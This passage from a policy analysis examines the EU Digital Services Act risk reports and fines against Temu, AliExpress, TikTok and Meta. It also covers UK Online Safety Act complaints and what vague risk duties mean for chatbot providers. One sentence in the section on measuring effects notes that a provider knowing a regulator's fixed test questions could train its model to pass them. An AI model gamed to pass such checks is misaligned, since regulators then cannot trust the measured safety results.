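The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, to publish a yearly overview of the main systemic risks and best practices for reducing them. The Board published its first report on 18 November 2025. The Humboldt Institute criticised it as largely a summary of what companies and campaign groups had already written. The Board detailed which company documents it had used, but not which academic studies, and it rarely showed which source supported which claim. It also listed safeguards without judging whether they worked.

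Another of the critique's objections, that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised, seems to be a misreading. As evidence, the critique quotes the Board's statement that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". The Board repeated this statement in its second report, just after explaining that a risk of harm differs from actual harm. The Board was describing risks, so the report is poor evidence that European regulators look only at past harm.

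The second report, by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), appeared on 1 July 2026 and drew on the assessments of 25 services. It is somewhat more useful than the first because it groups safeguards by type of service and includes a section on search engines. But the Board again declined to call any practice "best" or even "good", though it hopes to identify best practices in later years. It also warned companies not to treat the report as guidance on complying with the law.

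The Board treats generative AI mainly as something that worsens other risks. Its examples include sexual deepfakes, large numbers of realistic fake reviews, and advice that helps people groom or blackmail children. In most of these, someone deliberately misuses the technology. The Board also mentions concern about chatbots' effects on minors' mental well-being, which is closer to the problem with Robin.

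OpenAI has even less guidance than social networks had. The networks could read one another's assessments after the first round, but no other company has had to write one for a chatbot that the Commission designated in its own right. OpenAI can use the Board's report to check which subjects to cover, but not to decide how many wrong answers about an election are too many.

### What the Commission has punished

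The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules and not for a poor risk assessment. Temu's fine in May 2026 was the second, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*. The main cases about assessing or reducing risk all date from 2026:

| Date | Company | Outcome | The Commission's objection |
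|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Addictive design, including endless scrolling |
| 28 May | Temu | €200 million fine | Poor assessment of the risk of illegal products |
| 20 July | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Poor assessment and mitigation of the same risk |
| 6 November | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Repeated recommendation of potentially harmful videos |
| 17 November | Temu | Preliminary finding | Weak measures against illegal products |
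| 3 December | Meta | Preliminary finding | Poor assessment and mitigation of scam advertisements |

A company can reply to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes its final decision. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless", as quoted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). AliExpress plans to appeal its fine, DW reports.

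The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives three reasons for the fine. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. It had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. It also hadn't properly assessed whether its recommender system and deals with influencers could spread those goods further.

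To check the second point, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from Temu and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could choke a child.

AliExpress made a related mistake by overestimating how well its system detected and removed illegal products and not adequately assessing whether it had enough staff to review them, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that AliExpress's measures to reduce the risk were also ineffective.

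These decisions give chatbot companies a clearer idea of the minimum required than Article 34 does. An OpenAI assessment based on published research about language models in general would repeat Temu's first mistake. The Commission's method would also be cheaper for chatbots, because testers can ask thousands of questions without buying products or sending them to a laboratory. The Dutch data protection authority used much the same method when it tested chatbots' voting advice.

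But both fines concerned products that legislators had already banned and that a laboratory could examine. TikTok's case will be a better guide to how the Commission handles a chatbot's effect on well-being, because each video may be lawful and harmless on its own. The Commission will have to show that TikTok should have assessed the sequence of videos as a whole, and it would face the same difficulty with a three-hour chatbot conversation.

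Meta's case suggests that listing more risks does not necessarily reduce them. In 2024, Meta went beyond the DSA's four risk groups by adding a category for deception and fraud. Yet the European Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risk of scam advertisements, which Meta had identified, remained "largely unchanged" over the first four yearly assessments. If the Commission is right, Meta described the same problem four times without fixing it. A model provider could do the same, especially if nobody requires it to show that the failure rate has fallen.

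### Corrections that arrive too late

The decisions take so long that a company may have completely changed its service by the time it has to correct its assessment. The Commission found fault mainly with Temu's 2024 assessment. On 26 October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan to improve, which includes a risk analysis specific to its platform and "reliable metrics" for whether its measures work. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu then had four months to produce an interim assessment, so it was due in late February 2027.

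Euronews' *EU warns Temu over failing to stop sale of illegal and unsafe products* (2026) reported that the Commission warned Temu again three weeks after accepting the plan. This time it objected to the measures themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* refers to the separate duty to reduce risk. The Commission had therefore fined Temu for its assessment before deciding whether its safeguards were adequate.

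That delay is tolerable for a shopping site such as Temu, because two years later it still sells chargers and an unsafe charger is still unsafe. The delay would be much worse for a chatbot. A company that replaced its model every two months would go through a dozen models in two years, and the Commission would be ordering it to reassess one that nobody used anymore. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires reports by the time a model goes on sale, so they reach the regulator while they are still relevant, but they help only if someone reads them quickly.

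### Complaints about the British duties

The British assessments are harder to judge from outside, because most services don't have to publish even a summary of them. Three years after the OSA became law, Smith finds that "no-one is happy". Supporters complain that Ofcom has been too slow and cautious and that the Act hasn't made a real difference, while critics say that platforms remove too much lawful material and that the rules discourage people from running small, harmless forums.

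Both complaints could be justified. Before the Act passed, the government estimated that it would cover about 25,000 British providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. A volunteer who runs a village forum may spend a weekend on a risk assessment that prevents no harm, and a large video site may hire lawyers to write one that changes very little.

Small companies would be less of a problem among model providers, because few companies can afford to train a highly capable model. They would be just as much of a problem among companies that build on those models, where an exemption for small companies would exempt Pocketfriend.

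The effects of the duties are also hard to measure. If fewer children reported seeing self-harm videos after the Act took effect, the videos might have moved to another site, or children might have become more reluctant to admit watching them. Changes in chatbots would be easier to measure, because a regulator could save a set of questions before new duties begin and ask each later model the same ones, whereas the teenagers using TikTok change from year to year. A fall in dangerous answers would still be only indirect evidence that children were safer, and a provider that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

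### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A deeper objection to vague risk duties is that legislators tell companies to protect well-being but leave a company and a regulator to decide what that means for millions of people. TikTok, for example, uses software to break up sequences of similar videos, so it has to decide how many videos about sadness in a row are too many. In its assessment, TikTok doesn't give the number and explains only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". The Commission can find TikTok's measures inadequate without giving a number either.

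Palumbo's argument that EU treaties reserve such political choices for legislators is strongest when the risk involves lawful speech. Parliament can vote on whether to ban an unsafe toy, but no legislature has voted on how much misleading but lawful material about a referendum a platform should recommend. Article 34 still requires companies to assess how such material affects public debate, and a company worried about a fine may suppress more of it than legislators would have been willing to require.

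Smith makes a related argument about the UK, that people and companies should be able to predict what the law requires of them. He thinks this matters for users too, because a platform's duties affect what they can post. In September 2026 the Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, complained to a House of Lords committee that Ofcom's children's code reads like a technical document for companies. Smith replies that this is its purpose, since the Online Safety Act requires codes to be detailed enough for providers to understand what to do. He expects lawmakers to keep switching between flexible duties that are too uncertain and detailed rules that soon need changing.

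One defense of the duties is that they force companies to reveal choices they would otherwise make in secret. TikTok was already deciding how many sad videos to show before the DSA existed. Because platforms now have to publish their assessments, Isola could see that TikTok's evidence didn't support its rating, and Vergnolle could see that X had left out Grok. This benefit is real but modest as long as companies can omit the numbers and publish more than a year late.

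A better defence of vague duties is that they can adapt to new technology. Google added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its assessment without any amendment to the DSA, whereas British ministers needed a new power from Parliament before they could extend the OSA to standalone chatbots. Decisions such as the one against Temu can also make a vague duty more precise over time. But the Temu decision came almost three years after the first companies had to comply, and it clarified what counts as evidence, not how much harm is acceptable.

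The objection is stronger for model providers than for platforms. When Clipfield reduces a risk to public debate, it changes which of its users' videos people are likely to see, but not the videos themselves. When OpenAI reduces such a risk, it may change what ChatGPT tells everyone who asks about immigration or abortion. If the Commission can fine OpenAI for answers that are bad for public debate, it needs a much clearer standard than the one for feeds. Otherwise, the Commission itself will end up influencing the answers to political questions.
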